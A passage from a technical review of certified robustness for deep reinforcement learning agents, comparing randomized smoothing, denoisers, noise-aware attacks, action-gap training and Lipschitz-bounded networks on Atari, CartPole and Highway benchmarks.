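The certificate can fail badly if an attacker can perturb each noisy copy of the state separately, as an invented network with one input number shows. Its input range is divided into alternating stripes of width 0.0009 and 0.0001. In the wide stripes, left has the value 1 and right has the value 0, and in the narrow stripes the values are swapped. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise spreads across hundreds of stripes, so the smoothed values are 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right, and the radius is 0.128. But every point is within 0.00045 of a stripe where right has the higher value, so the attacker could make right the higher-valued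 action for every copy with changes nearly 300 times smaller than the radius.

For the same reason, a camera's natural noise can't serve as smoothing noise if the attacker can alter the image after the camera produces it. The agent has to add its own noise after the last point where the attacker can alter the image, and keep the noise samples secret if it relies on a finite number of them.

Gaussian noise pushes some pixel values below 0 or above 1. Clipping them back before they reach the network keeps the certificate valid, because clipping followed by the network is another function with outputs between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, and the proof covers any such function. Clipping the received observation before adding the noise is also safe, because it never moves two inputs further apart. But the clipping limits must stay fixed. If the agent clipped each noisy copy to a small interval around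 the received pixel value, the clipping rule would change with the attack, and the proof would no longer apply.

### Discarding implausible noisy copies

Most noisy copies of a state look unlike anything the agent would meet in the game. One option is to discard those that fail a plausibility test and average only the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines when the certified radius remains valid for classifiers after this filtering.

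With filtering, each vote share is the probability that a copy survives and votes for the label, divided by the probability that it survives. The ordinary formula limits how fast the numerator can change as the observation moves, but it doesn't account for changes in the denominator. In the simplest counterexample, the input is one number, $\sigma = 1$, and the filter keeps only copies below $-1$ or above 1, which vote for different labels. At $-0.1$, the label for copies below $-1$ gets 57.6% of the surviving votes. The ordinary formula then gives a radius of 0.19, but the decision changes at 0, which is only 0.1 away.

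The formula remains valid if the set of surviving inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set of images with all pixels between 0 and 1 is convex, but the set of images a game can display generally isn't, because averaging two frames with a ball in different positions gives an image with two faint balls.

For other sets, Khilji and colleagues keep the filtered classifier but compute its radius from the numerators alone. The equivalent for averaged Q-values is to count each discarded copy as $V_{\min}$ for every action. This scales every action's normalised value by the same factor, so their order stays the same and the ordinary proof applies. But the radius can shrink a lot. If the remaining copies give normalised values of 0.70 and 0.55 but nine out of ten copies were discarded, the formula must use 0.070 and 0.055. For $\sigma = 0.1$,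 the radius drops from 0.020 to 0.006.

A second method can recover some of this loss when the developer can prove a limit on how widely the surviving copies spread. Khilji and colleagues tested both methods on 2,000 small photographs, using a non-convex filter for which they had such a proof.

| Images correctly certified | At radius 0.2 | At radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, numerators only | 725 | 0 |
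| Filtered, with the limit on spread | 892 | 381 |
| No filter | 948 | 529 |

Plain smoothing did better at both radii. Another filter, released by someone else, keeps only copies the classifier is confident about. With this filter, the ordinary formula appeared to certify 60% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, but a valid calculation certified 32%. Smoothing without the filter certified 39%. They also searched for actual failures among 128 images and confirmed 12 where the label changed inside the claimed radius. Restricting the noise to feasible inputs has so far not enlarged valid radii. They ran these comparisons on image classifiers, and their one experiment with reinforcement learning agents doesn't certify robustness to altered observations.

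### Attacks outside the ball

A visible patch is usually far outside any certified ball. Turning a square of 10 by 10 pixels from black to white is a change of length 10. With 10,000 draws, certifying a policy against this change would require a $\sigma$ of at least 4.4.

A radius that large might not be desirable anyway. Suppose the ball in a game covers eight pixels and differs from the background by half the brightness range. Erasing the ball changes the frame by a vector of length $0.5\sqrt{8} \approx 1.41$. Any larger radius guarantees that the agent acts the same with and without the ball. Ignoring the ball is harmless at some steps, but an agent with such radii at every step would never react to it.

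Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, study an attacker who changes the environment itself by rearranging objects before the episode starts, and makes no changes afterward. In their test environment, the cooking game Overcooked, the attacker may put an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot. They measure an attack by the number of such changes, not by a norm on the observation. Their attack substantially reduced the rewards of common agents, and they found that existing robust training methods may not be suitable against it.

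If a rearranged kitchen produced an observation inside the certified ball, the smoothed policy would still take the same action. But the proof would no longer show that the attack had no effect on that step. The observation is now accurate and the counter really does hold an onion, so the same action may lead to a different next state or reward. The right response may be a different action, and the certificate does not rule this out.

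The guarantee also does not cover tampering during training. An attacker who falsifies rewards or training data can produce a network that assigns higher Q-values to bad actions than to good ones, and smoothing will certify those bad actions just as it would good ones.

Continuous actions need a different kind of guarantee. If an agent outputs a steering command between $-1$ and 1, almost any perturbation changes it slightly, so no positive radius keeps it exactly the same. Averaging over noise can still limit the size of the change. By the halved Lipschitz constant, a perturbation of length 0.01 moves the average command by at most 0.08 when $\sigma = 0.1$. Wu and colleagues suggest smoothing the policy directly for agents that don't use Q-values, but their radius requires a finite list of actions in which one clearly scores highest.

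## How large are the radii of trained agents, and can training enlarge them?

In Freeway, an Atari game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road, some of the agents that Wu and colleagues tested have certified radii above 2.0. In Pong, no radius can exceed 0.067 at the noise levels that suit the game. Both figures are for pixels scaled between 0 and 1, so they differ by a factor of about 30. The radii also depend heavily on the training method, but some agents with large radii play badly.

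### Nine training methods in four environments

Wu and colleagues compared ordinary deep Q-learning with eight alternatives, most of which other groups had designed to resist attacks. Several of these alternatives use projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that changes the input in small steps while keeping the total change within a set limit. Each step moves the input in the direction that most harms the agent's decision.

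| Method | How it differs from ordinary training |
|---|---|
| StdTrain | No difference |
| GaussAug | Adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every frame |
| AdvTrain | Attacks half of the frames with PGD |
| GradDQN | Attacks the frames and maximises the average of the worst returns |
| NoisyNet | Adds noise to the network's weights to encourage exploration |
| SA-MDP (PGD) | Penalises changes of the best action, using perturbations found by PGD |
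| SA-MDP (CVX) | Uses the same kind of penalty with a provable bound instead of PGD |
| RadialRL | Trains on an upper bound of the loss under perturbation |
| CARRL | Leaves training alone, but picks the action whose Q-value has the highest provable lower bound |

The radii for each setting are averages over ten episodes. Episodes lasted 500 steps in the Atari games, 200 in CartPole and 30 in Highway. The Atari noise levels ranged from $\sigma = 0.001$ to $\sigma = 4.0$. At the highest level, the standard deviation of the noise is four times the difference between black and white. The Atari comparison leaves out CARRL, NoisyNet and GradDQN.

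On Freeway, RadialRL has the largest radii at every noise level up to $\sigma = 1.0$, where its radius peaks at 1.6. Beyond that it shrinks, while the radii of both SA-MDP agents keep growing and pass 2.0 as $\sigma$ rises to 4.0. Which method looks most robust therefore depends on $\sigma$. StdTrain, GaussAug and AdvTrain have small radii at every noise level, and their scores drop quickly as the noise increases. Wu and colleagues put the best $\sigma$ for StdTrain and GaussAug at around 0.1.

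Wu and colleagues trained GaussAug with noise of 0.005 because that level gave the best performance under attack. They then smoothed the agent with $\sigma = 0.1$, 20 times the training noise, so its poor result doesn't show that training with noise is useless.

SA-MDP (CVX) has the largest radii on Pong. Wu and colleagues suggest that RadialRL does worse there because its worst-case loss is harder to optimise in that game. On CartPole, the methods are indistinguishable at low noise, but CARRL does better than the others as $\sigma$ grows. On Highway, CARRL's advantage appears at low noise instead, and SA-MDP (PGD) keeps its actions stable over a wide range of $\sigma$. The companion website, CROP-leaderboard, plots the radius of every method at each time step.

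No training method is best in all four environments. Even an agent trained without any defence tolerates noise well on CartPole, but on Freeway the same training gives small radii and a rapidly falling score.

### Low radii when nothing is at stake

In Pong, the radius rises and falls in a regular cycle that all the training methods share. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two periods of 80 frames each, both of which end with a point for the agent:

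1. The ball starts moving towards the opponent, and the radius is low.
2. The opponent returns the ball, and the radius gradually rises.
3. The ball flies towards the agent, which hits it back. The radius climbs rapidly.
4. The opponent misses, the ball disappears, and the radius drops sharply.

A proposed explanation is that the radius depends on how much the choice of action matters. When the ball is far away or off the screen, every move leads to about the same future reward, so the Q-values are nearly equal and a small perturbation can reorder them. As the ball approaches, the choice of move determines whether the agent loses the point, so the action gap widens.

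The average radius over all time steps therefore mixes fragile moments that hardly affect the result with robust ones that decide it. Two agents could have the same average even if one is robust when the ball arrives and the other only when the screen is empty. In their introduction, Wu and colleagues suggest training methods that focus on vulnerable states. In Pong, this would direct much of the effort to moments when the agent has nothing important to do. Their later suggestion to take account of states where the agent is confident fits the pattern better.

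But attacks on the low-radius steps could still do harm. A Q-value estimates the reward for one action followed by good play. One wrong move while the ball is far away barely reduces the reward because the agent can correct it, but an attacker who controls 30 such moves in a row could leave the paddle at the wrong end of the screen when the ball returns.

### What a radius of 1.6 requires

RadialRL's radius of 1.6 on Freeway implies an oddly large gap between its Q-values. With 10,000 draws and $\sigma = 1.0$, the formula can return 1.6 only if the average Q-values of the two best actions differ by more than 80% of the value range. A single step in Freeway rarely matters that much, because a chicken that pauses when it should advance can advance at the next step and finish the crossing slightly later.

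Such a wide gap is therefore unlikely to reflect a real difference in future reward. More likely, images with this much noise push the network's outputs far outside their usual range, and CROP-LoAct then clips them, which could leave one action near $V_{\max}$ and the others near $V_{\min}$. The certificate would still be valid because it applies to the clipped network, but the agent would choose the same action for almost any screen.

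A radius of 1.6 is also larger than the perturbation needed to erase an eight-pixel ball at half contrast, which has size 1.41. An agent with this radius is certified to act the same whether or not an object of that size and contrast, such as a small car, is on the screen.

Wu and colleagues report that RadialRL and both SA-MDP agents keep their Freeway scores even at $\sigma = 4.0$, but other evidence, some of it from the same paper, suggests that the agents don't play well at this noise level.

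### How much score smoothing costs

Sun and colleagues smoothed existing agents in three Atari games without retraining them, using $\sigma = 0.1$ for Pong and Freeway and 0.05 for RoadRunner. They rescaled the scores so that an ordinary, unsmoothed agent gets 1.000, then averaged them over the games. Smoothing cut the average clean score from 0.926 to 0.310 for RadialRL (which they call RadialDQN), from 0.949 to 0.345 for an agent trained with SA-MDP, and from 1.000 to 0.424 for the ordinary agent.

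The scores in the separate games help to explain the difference from *CROP*:

| Agent, no attack | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadialRL | 21.0 | 32.6 | 39,620 |
| RadialRL, smoothed | −21.0 | 22.2 | 13,420 |
| SA-MDP | 21.0 | 30.0 | 46,680 |
| SA-MDP, smoothed | −21.0 | 22.2 | 18,520 |
| Ordinary agent | 21.0 | 34.0 | 48,320 |
| Ordinary agent, smoothed | −20.8 | 22.2 | 29,640 |

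The two papers' findings on Pong are consistent. In *CROP*, Wu and colleagues recommend a $\sigma$ between 0.01 and 0.03 for that game. Sun and colleagues used at least three times as much, and agents that had won every point then lost nearly every point. *CROP* doesn't include RoadRunner, so the papers can't be compared on that game.

The results on Freeway conflict. Sun and colleagues found that RadialRL lost about ten points at $\sigma = 0.1$, while Wu and colleagues saw no loss at a noise level 40 times higher.

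One possible explanation is that Sun and colleagues used only 100 noise draws for their radii, since rough averages could make an agent choose the wrong action more often. But random mistakes would affect different networks differently, and the smoothed agents all scored 22.2 with a standard deviation of 2.2, as did a fourth agent trained with WocaR, another robust method.

Four networks with different training would be unlikely to produce identical results if their actions depended on the traffic. The simplest explanation is that all four take the same action at almost every step, presumably moving up, and cross the road whenever no car is in the way. PGD with a budget of up to 0.05 per pixel left the smoothed RadialRL agent's score at exactly 22.2. The smoothed ordinary agent's score fell to 0 under the weakest of these attacks, so its action does depend on the input, but apparently not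 on the cars' positions.

If this explanation is right, the score would stay flat as $\sigma$ rises further, because more noise can barely lower the score of an agent that already ignores the cars. Such an agent would also have a large certified radius. But the explanation wouldn't account for why Wu and colleagues saw no drop between low and high noise.

The length of their runs may be part of the answer. Sun and colleagues use 2,500 steps for their episode-level bounds. If points come at a steady rate, 32.6 points over 2,500 steps correspond to 6.5 over 500, and 22.2 correspond to 4.4. The loss would then shrink from about ten points to about two, which is easier to overlook in a plot.

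*CROP* provides some evidence of such a loss. Wu and colleagues computed lower bounds on the score under attack for runs of 200 steps. For SA-MDP (CVX) with a perturbation budget of 0.001, the bound fell from 3 points at $\sigma = 0.005$ to 1 point at large $\sigma$. At high noise, most of this agent's radii are far larger than 0.001, so an attacker with that budget could have changed few actions, if any. The drop probably reflects worse play by the smoothed agent, and Wu and colleagues cite performance as an advantage of small $\sigma$ in this case. The evidence is weak because the run started from a single initial state. A log of the actions at $\sigma = 0.1$ and above would settle the question.

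### A denoiser in front of the Q-network

The agents in *CROP* lose score under smoothing because their networks never learned to process images with so much noise. Sun and colleagues' method, S-DQN, addresses this by placing a denoising network in front of a trained Q-network. The denoiser cleans each noisy frame, and the Q-network computes its values from the result. Sun and colleagues adapted the idea from image classification and used an existing denoiser design, DnCNN.

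Training changes only the denoiser's weights. It repeats two steps:

1. The agent plays the game. At each step, the program adds Gaussian noise to the frame $s$, passes the noisy frame $\tilde s$ through the denoiser $D$, and takes the action with the highest value $Q(D(\tilde s), a)$, or occasionally a random action. It stores the clean frame, the action, the reward $r$ and the next clean frame $s'$.
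2. The program draws a batch of stored steps, adds fresh noise to the frames, and adjusts the denoiser to reduce a weighted sum of two losses.

The first loss measures how well the denoiser restores the frame. With $N$ input numbers, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \frac{1}{N}\,\|D(\tilde s) - s\|_2^2.$$

The second loss, the temporal-difference loss, measures how well the Q-value of the denoised frame agrees with the reward that followed. It penalises the size of

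$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(D(\tilde s),a).$$

Ordinary Q-learning trains the Q-network with the same expression. Here the target uses the clean next frame, so noise affects only the Q-value being updated.

The temporal-difference loss is a useful addition to the reconstruction loss, which weights every pixel equally. If a ball covers 8 of 7,056 pixels, erasing it during denoising barely raises the reconstruction loss but can sharply raise the temporal-difference loss, because the Q-network's value estimates depend on the ball.

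The certificate is still valid with the denoiser. The agent adds its noise before the denoiser, so the denoiser and the Q-network together act as one base network, and the proof applies to any base network.

Training S-DQN's denoiser for 300,000 frames took about 12 hours, compared with 17 hours for RadialRL and 40 for SA-MDP, but S-DQN also needs a trained Q-network to start from. The best version, S-DQN (Radial), starts from a RadialRL network, so a developer would have to train that first.

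The next table compares this version with RadialRL. "Attacked" means under a PGD attack that can change each pixel by up to 0.05, about 13 of 255 brightness levels. The smoothed agents faced a stronger version of the attack.

| Agent | Average score, clean | Average score, attacked | Pong, attacked | Freeway, attacked | RoadRunner, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadialRL | 0.926 | 0.210 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 620 |
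| RadialRL, smoothed without retraining | 0.310 | 0.240 | −21.0 | 22.2 | 3,180 |
| S-DQN (Radial) | 0.929 | 0.735 | 20.8 | 32.0 | 13,020 |

On clean frames, the denoiser recovers almost all of the score lost to smoothing. Under attack, it gives a much higher score than either alternative, although the RoadRunner score still falls by two thirds. The attacked scores come from only five episodes per setting.

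In all three games, the certified radii of S-DQN (Radial) are the largest that Sun and colleagues report:

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-DQN (Radial) | 0.1044 | 0.1134 | 0.0576 |
| S-DQN (S-PGD), which also trains on attacked frames | 0.0502 | 0.0766 | 0.0520 |
| S-DQN (Vanilla), built on an ordinary Q-network | 0.0619 | 0.0774 | 0.0502 |
| RadialRL, smoothed | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
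| SA-MDP, smoothed | 0.0615 | 0.0665 | 0.0000 |
| Ordinary agent, smoothed | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the denoiser, because the S-DQN agents vote while the other three average their Q-values. With 100 draws, averaging certifies nothing unless the action gap exceeds 24.5% of the value range, so a radius of zero may only reflect narrower gaps. The number of draws also caps the radii of the S-DQN agents, and S-DQN (Radial) comes within 3% of the cap on Freeway. A fairer test would apply voting to the same RadialRL network with and without the denoiser.

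For the same reason, S-DQN (Radial)'s radius of 0.1134 on Freeway doesn't show that it is less robust than the RadialRL agent in *CROP*, which has a radius of 1.6. Wu and colleagues used ten times as much noise and 100 times as many draws to get the larger radius.

The two papers' rankings of RadialRL and SA-MDP on Freeway are harder to reconcile. Wu and colleagues found larger radii for RadialRL at every $\sigma$ up to 1.0, but Sun and colleagues found a positive radius only for SA-MDP. Increasing the number of draws from 100 to 10,000 would probably not put RadialRL ahead. Action gaps too narrow to certify with 100 draws can give a radius of at most 0.076 with 10,000, whereas the average for SA-MDP would rise from 0.0665 to at least 0.082. This calculation ignores sampling noise and assumes the extra draws leave the average Q-values unchanged. Different estimates of the value range might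 explain the reversal.

Agents with similar radii can differ greatly in skill. On Pong, the smoothed SA-MDP agent has a radius of 0.0615 and S-DQN (Vanilla) has a radius of 0.0619, but the smoothed SA-MDP agent loses 21 to 0, while S-DQN (Vanilla) wins by more than 20 points on average.

The certificates also explain little of S-DQN's performance under attack. A change of 0.05 to every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame has a Euclidean length of 4.2, about 37 times the largest radius in the table. The high scores in the attacked games are therefore empirical results that the certificates don't guarantee, and a better attack could lower them.

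### Attacks that allow for the noise

A better attack did lower them for one version of S-DQN. Ordinary PGD looks for a perturbation that changes the network's decision on the perturbed frame without added noise, but that perturbation may fail on most of the noisy copies that a smoothed agent uses.

Sun and colleagues' Smoothed Attack adds a fresh draw of Gaussian noise at every step of the search. It then computes which small change to the frame would make the agent's preferred action less likely on the noisy copy, applies that change, and shrinks the total perturbation if it exceeds the budget. Over many steps, the search favours changes that work for typical noise draws. The two attacks had the following effect on S-DQN (Vanilla), with a budget of 0.05 per pixel:

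| Game | No attack | Ordinary PGD | Smoothed Attack with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

On Freeway, the Smoothed Attack lowers the agent's score by four fifths, while ordinary PGD barely affects it. Across the three games, the average loss is 61.8% under the Smoothed Attack and 23.6% under ordinary PGD.

The gain is smaller for PA-AD, an attack that trains a second agent to choose the direction of each perturbation. Adding noise to its search raises the average loss from 48.1% to 55.4%. Even without this noise, PA-AD was much stronger than ordinary PGD against this agent on Freeway, where it cut the score to 19.8.

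Published scores of smoothed agents under ordinary PGD, including those in *CROP*, may therefore be too optimistic, though this doesn't affect the certified radii. The Smoothed Attack may not be the strongest possible either, because it uses only one noise draw per step, and an attacker with more computing power could average over many. For agents with continuous actions, Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between attacks with and without the added noise.

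S-DQN's score under the attack also depends heavily on the Q-network behind the denoiser. On Freeway, S-DQN (Vanilla) drops to 6.6 points, well below the roughly 22 that an agent seems to get by ignoring the cars, while S-DQN (Radial) still scores 32.0. S-DQN (S-PGD), which uses an ordinary Q-network but trains the denoiser on attacked frames, scores 25.6.

### Training for a wider action gap

S-DQN's losses don't include the certified radius. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (January 2025) tries to increase it directly during training, with a method called Certified-rAdius-Maximizing Policy (CAMP). CAMP mainly targets a radius for the whole episode, which is the total perturbation an attacker can spread over all steps without pushing the expected score below a chosen level $\xi$.

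The usual way to compute that radius is useless for training. The developer plays thousands of noisy episodes, counts how many reach each score, and searches for the largest perturbation budget that keeps the bound above $\xi$. Counts and searches don't show how a small change to the network's weights would change the result. CAMP replaces the counts with the expected score $\mathbb{E}[F]$ of a noisy episode. If every score lies between $A$ and $B$, the expected score stays at or above $\xi$ for any total perturbation up to

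$$\sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac{\mathbb{E}[F]-A}{B-A}\Big) - \Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac{\xi-A}{B-A}\Big)\right].$$

For CartPole with scores from 0 to 200, $\sigma = 0.2$ and a target of 100, an expected score of 180 gives a radius of 0.256, and an expected score of 190 gives 0.329. The formula doesn't have the factor of one half that appears in the per-step radius, because here one value approaches a fixed target, while in the per-step case two Q-values can approach each other.

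CAMP then breaks the episode into steps. An attacker lowers the score by making the agent choose worse actions, so training should make each action harder to change. The paper's local radius theorem states that the best expected return from a given step onwards doesn't fall if the perturbation $\delta_i$ at each step $i$ satisfies

$$\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac{\bar Q(s_i,a^{(1)})-l_i}{u_i-l_i}\Big) - \Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac{\bar Q(s_i,a^{(2)})-l_i}{u_i-l_i}\Big)\right].$$

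Here $\bar Q$ is the noise-averaged Q-value under an optimal network, $a^{(1)}$ and $a^{(2)}$ are the two best actions, and $l_i$ and $u_i$ are bounds for that step. The formula is the one from *CROP*, but with a separate value range at each step. The theorem describes $l_i$ and $u_i$ as bounds on the averaged values, but the proof of the radius holds only if they bound the network's outputs before averaging. This difference would matter for a certificate, since the averaged values can span a much narrower range. It matters less here because CAMP uses the theorem only to justify widening the action gap.

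The loss that does this contains neither $\Phi^{-1}$ nor the value range. For an observation with noise $\Delta$, it is

$$\lambda \max\big\{0,\; \eta - \big[Q(s+\Delta,a^{(1)}) - Q(s+\Delta,a^{(2)})\big]\big\},$$

where the two actions are now the best and second-best for the noisy observation. The loss is positive until the gap reaches $\eta$, which the experiments set to the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in the training batch. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the gap counts relative to the other goals.

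Widening the gap on each noisy copy doesn't always enlarge the radius. Suppose the action left has value 6 and right has value 2 on half of the copies, and the values are swapped on the rest. The gap is 4 on every copy, but the two actions have equal averages, so the radius is zero. Widening every gap to 8 would leave the averages equal and the radius at zero.

CAMP reduces this risk with a second network, the reference network, which learns by ordinary Q-learning on noisy observations. The gap loss is meant to apply only where the reference network confirms that the leading action is better. The main network, which will play the game, also learns to imitate the reference network's preferences among actions. CAMP includes this step, called policy imitation, because adding the gap loss to ordinary Q-learning inflated the Q-values and made training unstable.

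Imitation also limits how much training can reduce the gap loss by simply scaling up the Q-values. Doubling all Q-values doubles every gap but leaves the certified radius unchanged. To compare the networks' preferences, CAMP converts each network's Q-values into shares that add up to 1 and depend on the differences between the values. Doubling the main network's Q-values changes its shares, which raises the imitation loss.

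### What CAMP gained

The experiments cover CartPole, Highway, Freeway, Bank Heist and a one-point version of Pong. The main baseline agents train on noisy observations with the same $\sigma$ that smoothing later uses, so they are much better prepared for the noise than the GaussAug agents in *CROP*. Each certification used 10,000 noisy games.

CAMP's largest improvement was on a version of CartPole in which the agent sees the last five observations. At $\sigma = 0.4$, it doubled the certified expected score for total perturbations between 0.2 and 1.0. A total of 1.0, spread evenly over 200 steps, allows about 0.07 per step. CAMP also clearly beat the baseline on Highway, but its gains were smaller in the Atari games, where $\sigma$ was 0.05 or 0.1 after rescaling the pixels.

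Training with CAMP took about twice as long as training the baseline in most environments. On Freeway, for example, it took 29.75 GPU hours instead of 14.60. In tests without noise, the two scored nearly the same, except on the five-observation version of CartPole, where CAMP scored 195.81 and the baseline 199.50. Results varied little with $\lambda$ unless a small $\lambda$ was combined with strong noise or a large $\lambda$ with weak noise.

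These results concern whole episodes, and the per-step radius doesn't apply to the agent that CAMP certifies, which acts on one noisy copy of the state per step. The closest measurement to a per-step radius is each CartPole agent's smallest action gap in 10,000 games. It was zero for the baseline and usually positive for CAMP, but never more than 0.0002. Even if the Q-values had a range of only 1, a smoothed gap of that size would give a linear radius of about 0.0002 at $\sigma = 0.8$. Some of the other gaps, such as $1.86 \times 10^{-9}$, are powers of two, as they would be if they were the smallest differences the computer could store.

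The minimum gap is also a poor measure of progress. A CartPole agent has to push left in some states and right in others, and somewhere between them the two actions must have equal Q-values. The more games the agent plays, the closer it is likely to come to such a tie, even if its gaps are wide elsewhere. The share of steps whose gap exceeds a given fraction of the value range would be more informative.

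CAMP agents also withstood PGD and a stronger variant better than the baseline in most tests with noise. On Highway, the baseline's score dropped significantly at total budgets of 0.4 or more, while CAMP agents trained with noise were unaffected. At each step, the attack stops once the perturbed observation makes the network select the attacker's target action. If the agent adds its noise afterward, the attack has the same weakness as ordinary PGD against S-DQN, and an attack that accounts for the noise could reduce the scores further.

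## Can the Q-network be bounded without adding noise?

A developer can use the Q-network's weights to prove a limit on how much its outputs can change when the input changes. This certifies the original policy, whereas smoothing certifies an averaged one that may play much worse. The certificate also has no failure probability, because it doesn't rely on samples. But the provable limits are often far too pessimistic unless the developer builds or trains the network with them in mind.

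### Multiplying the layers

A typical Q-network alternates between linear layers and activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a constant vector. The activation function is usually ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero.

The spectral norm of a matrix, written $\|A\|_2$, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Two inputs at distance $d$ are therefore at most $\|A_1\|_2\,d$ apart after the first layer. The added constants shift both by the same amount, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. Repeating the argument for all $k$ layers gives a Lipschitz constant for the whole network:

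$$L = \|A_1\|_2\,\|A_2\|_2\cdots\|A_k\|_2.$$

This constant limits the length of the change in the whole output vector. If a perturbation of length $d$ changes the outputs by a vector $v$, then $\|v\|_2 \le Ld$. The gap $G$ between the two best (unsmoothed) Q-values changes by $v_1 - v_2$, which is the dot product of $v$ with a vector whose only nonzero entries are 1 and $-1$. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so the gap shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,Ld$, and the certified radius is

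$$r = \frac{G}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

If $L$ limits only each output separately, the radius is $G/(2L)$, as for smoothed Q-values.

If three layers each have a spectral norm of 5 and the gap is 1, then $L = 125$, and the radius is 0.004 by the formula for separate outputs or 0.0057 by the other formula. Two more layers of the same norm would divide both radii by 25.

The product of the layer norms is a loose bound because it assumes that each layer most stretches whatever the previous layer stretched most. Suppose the layers act on two numbers. The first layer multiplies them by 5 and 0.2, the second by 0.2 and 5, and the last by 5 and 0.2. Each layer has a norm of 5, so the product is 125, but the whole network can stretch the first number by at most 5 and the second by at most 0.2. With the true constant of 5, the formula for separate outputs gives a radius of 0.1, which is 25 times the radius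 it gives with the product.

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every large network. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses a layer-by-layer bound for reinforcement learning policies. Pruning, which sets weights to zero, never raises this bound, but the paper notes that the bound can be loose compared with the policy's true sensitivity. A bound that holds only near one state reflects that sensitivity better, although pruning can make this local bound worse.

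The same multiplication works when an attacker can change every input number by a small amount. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) uses it for agents that learn by imitating recorded behaviour. The paper replaces the spectral norm with the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the matrix, which limits how far any output can move when each input changes by at most a fixed amount.

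### Networks built to change slowly

A developer can also fix the constant in advance and allow only weights that respect it. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, compared four ways to do this on Pong. They used PPO, a training method that learns which actions to prefer without estimating Q-values. Their designs differ in how they limit each layer:

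- Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm.
- AOL rescales the columns of each matrix so that its norm is at most 1, and training tends to bring all its stretch factors close to 1.
- Cayley layers use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector.
- Sandwich layers limit two matrices and the activation between them jointly, so a single matrix may have a norm above 1.

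The table gives the average final score without any attack, where 21 is a perfect score. An ordinary network scored 20.1, and its Lipschitz constant was at least 738.

| Certified constant | Spectral normalisation | AOL | Cayley | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −20.2 | −18.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 |
| 10 | −19.4 | −16.9 | 17.8 | 19.5 |
| 20 | −18.7 | −9.3 | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
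| 100 | 14.8 | 8.9 | 20.4 | 20.2 |

A Lipschitz limit of 20 doesn't lower the score of an agent built with Sandwich layers, but an agent with spectral normalisation loses almost every point at the same limit. Barbara and colleagues searched each network for the steepest change they could find. With spectral normalisation and a limit of 20, the steepest was only about 6, which suggests that these networks can't get nearly as steep as the limit allows.

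A tighter bound doesn't guarantee better performance, though. At a limit of 10, the steepest change found was 9.0 for Cayley and 6.9 for Sandwich, so Cayley's bound was tighter, but Sandwich scored higher and withstood stronger attacks. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of functions Sandwich layers can represent. They also suggest that the agents with a limit of 5 might have improved with longer training.

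Some tasks need abrupt decisions. For example, the best policy for swinging a pendulum upright switches suddenly between pushing one way and the other. A limit of 4 barely lowered the reward, from −153 to −157, and the agent kept the pendulum upright under an attack that made the unconstrained agent fail. However, a limit of 3 harmed performance.

On Pong, the Sandwich agent with a Lipschitz limit of 10 withstood Euclidean attacks more than ten times as large as those that beat the ordinary network. Barbara and colleagues show this empirically and don't report certified radii. If the agent always took the action with the highest output, a gap of 1 between its two highest outputs would give a certified radius of $1/(\sqrt2\times 10) \approx 0.07$, in the units of the network's input.

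A small Lipschitz constant doesn't by itself make a Q-network's choices robust, because scaling down all the Q-values shrinks the gap between the two highest Q-values along with the constant. A Q-network also has less freedom than a policy network to rescale its outputs, because they have to predict actual rewards.

A policy described as "Lipschitz-constrained" doesn't always have a proven Lipschitz bound. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that developers often penalise steep changes during training instead, and that earlier work on humanoid robots did so mainly to reduce oscillating movements. This penalty makes the policy smoother at the states it meets in training but doesn't guarantee the same at other states. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) enforces a global Lipschitz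 bound, but lists certification in reinforcement learning as future work.

### Pushing a box through the network

A global Lipschitz constant has to hold across the entire input space, including where the network is steepest, while interval bounds only have to hold for inputs near the current observation. The interval calculation starts with a box in which each input number may differ from its observed value by at most $\varepsilon$, then finds the lowest and highest value each unit in the next layer could take. Those limits become the box for the layer after it, and the calculation repeats until each action has a lower and an upper limit on its Q-value.

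The interval bounds are valid but can be wide, because the method treats units in the same layer as if they varied independently. Suppose an input $x$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, one hidden unit returns $x+1$, another returns $x$, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 1, but the interval bounds are 0.8 and 1.2.

Linear bounds avoid this error by expressing each limit as a function of the original input, so the two copies of $x$ cancel. They lose precision only at ReLU units whose input could be either positive or negative. If that input lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the method Fast-Lin encloses the unit's output between two parallel lines:

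$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

For $l=-1$ and $u=3$, the lower line reaches $-0.75$ at $z=-1$, although ReLU never returns a negative number. With a larger box, more units can be either active or inactive, and each enclosure is looser.

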